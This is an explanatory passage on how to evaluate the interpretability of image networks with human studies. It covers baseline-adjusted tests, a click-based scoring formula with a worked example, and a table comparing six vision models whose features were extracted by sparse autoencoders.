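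Tests of performance can mislead too. A common test shows people images that strongly activate a unit in a network and images that don't, then asks which of two new images will activate it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. This should have reduced people's accuracy to chance, or 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. An earlier study had ranked the first network as more interpretable than the second, but subtracting these baselines reverses the order.

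Sankaran points out in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* that knowing people can work through a model by hand isn't enough to know how much effort it takes. HIVE participants needed an average of 13.6 minutes for the ProtoPNet studies and 6.9 for GradCAM.

In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that computer vision researchers have spent nearly all their effort comparing explanation methods and should compare models instead. They want to know whether independent evaluators can understand a model, because experts may only confirm what they already expect.

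Colin and colleagues put this into practice with 377 people and six image networks. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features (here, internal units rather than inputs) and showed people images that strongly activated each one. Some people then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond. If the clicked point has a higher activation than a share *p* of the image, and the image's average activation is higher than a share *m*, the score is

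0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

With m = 0.8, a click at p = 0.95 scores 0.875 and one at p = 0.4 scores 0.25. A click at the average level always scores 0.5, whether the feature responds to a small spot or a large area, so scores can be compared across networks. Other people described the features in words, and a program measured how well their descriptions agreed.

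| Network | Click score (out of 100) | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The bottom four are general-purpose networks, and all scored below the ViT-B network of similar size. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores in both tests. Interpretability did not correlate with performance on any benchmark the researchers examined, though six networks are too few to rule out a link.

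None of the six is interpretable by design, and the scores depend partly on the autoencoders that extracted the features. Researchers could give the same tests to a prototype network or a concept bottleneck, using its own prototypes or concepts. The tests would show whether people can predict when one part of the model responds, but not whether they catch the model's errors or make better decisions with it. In the apartment experiments, being able to predict the model did not help people do either.
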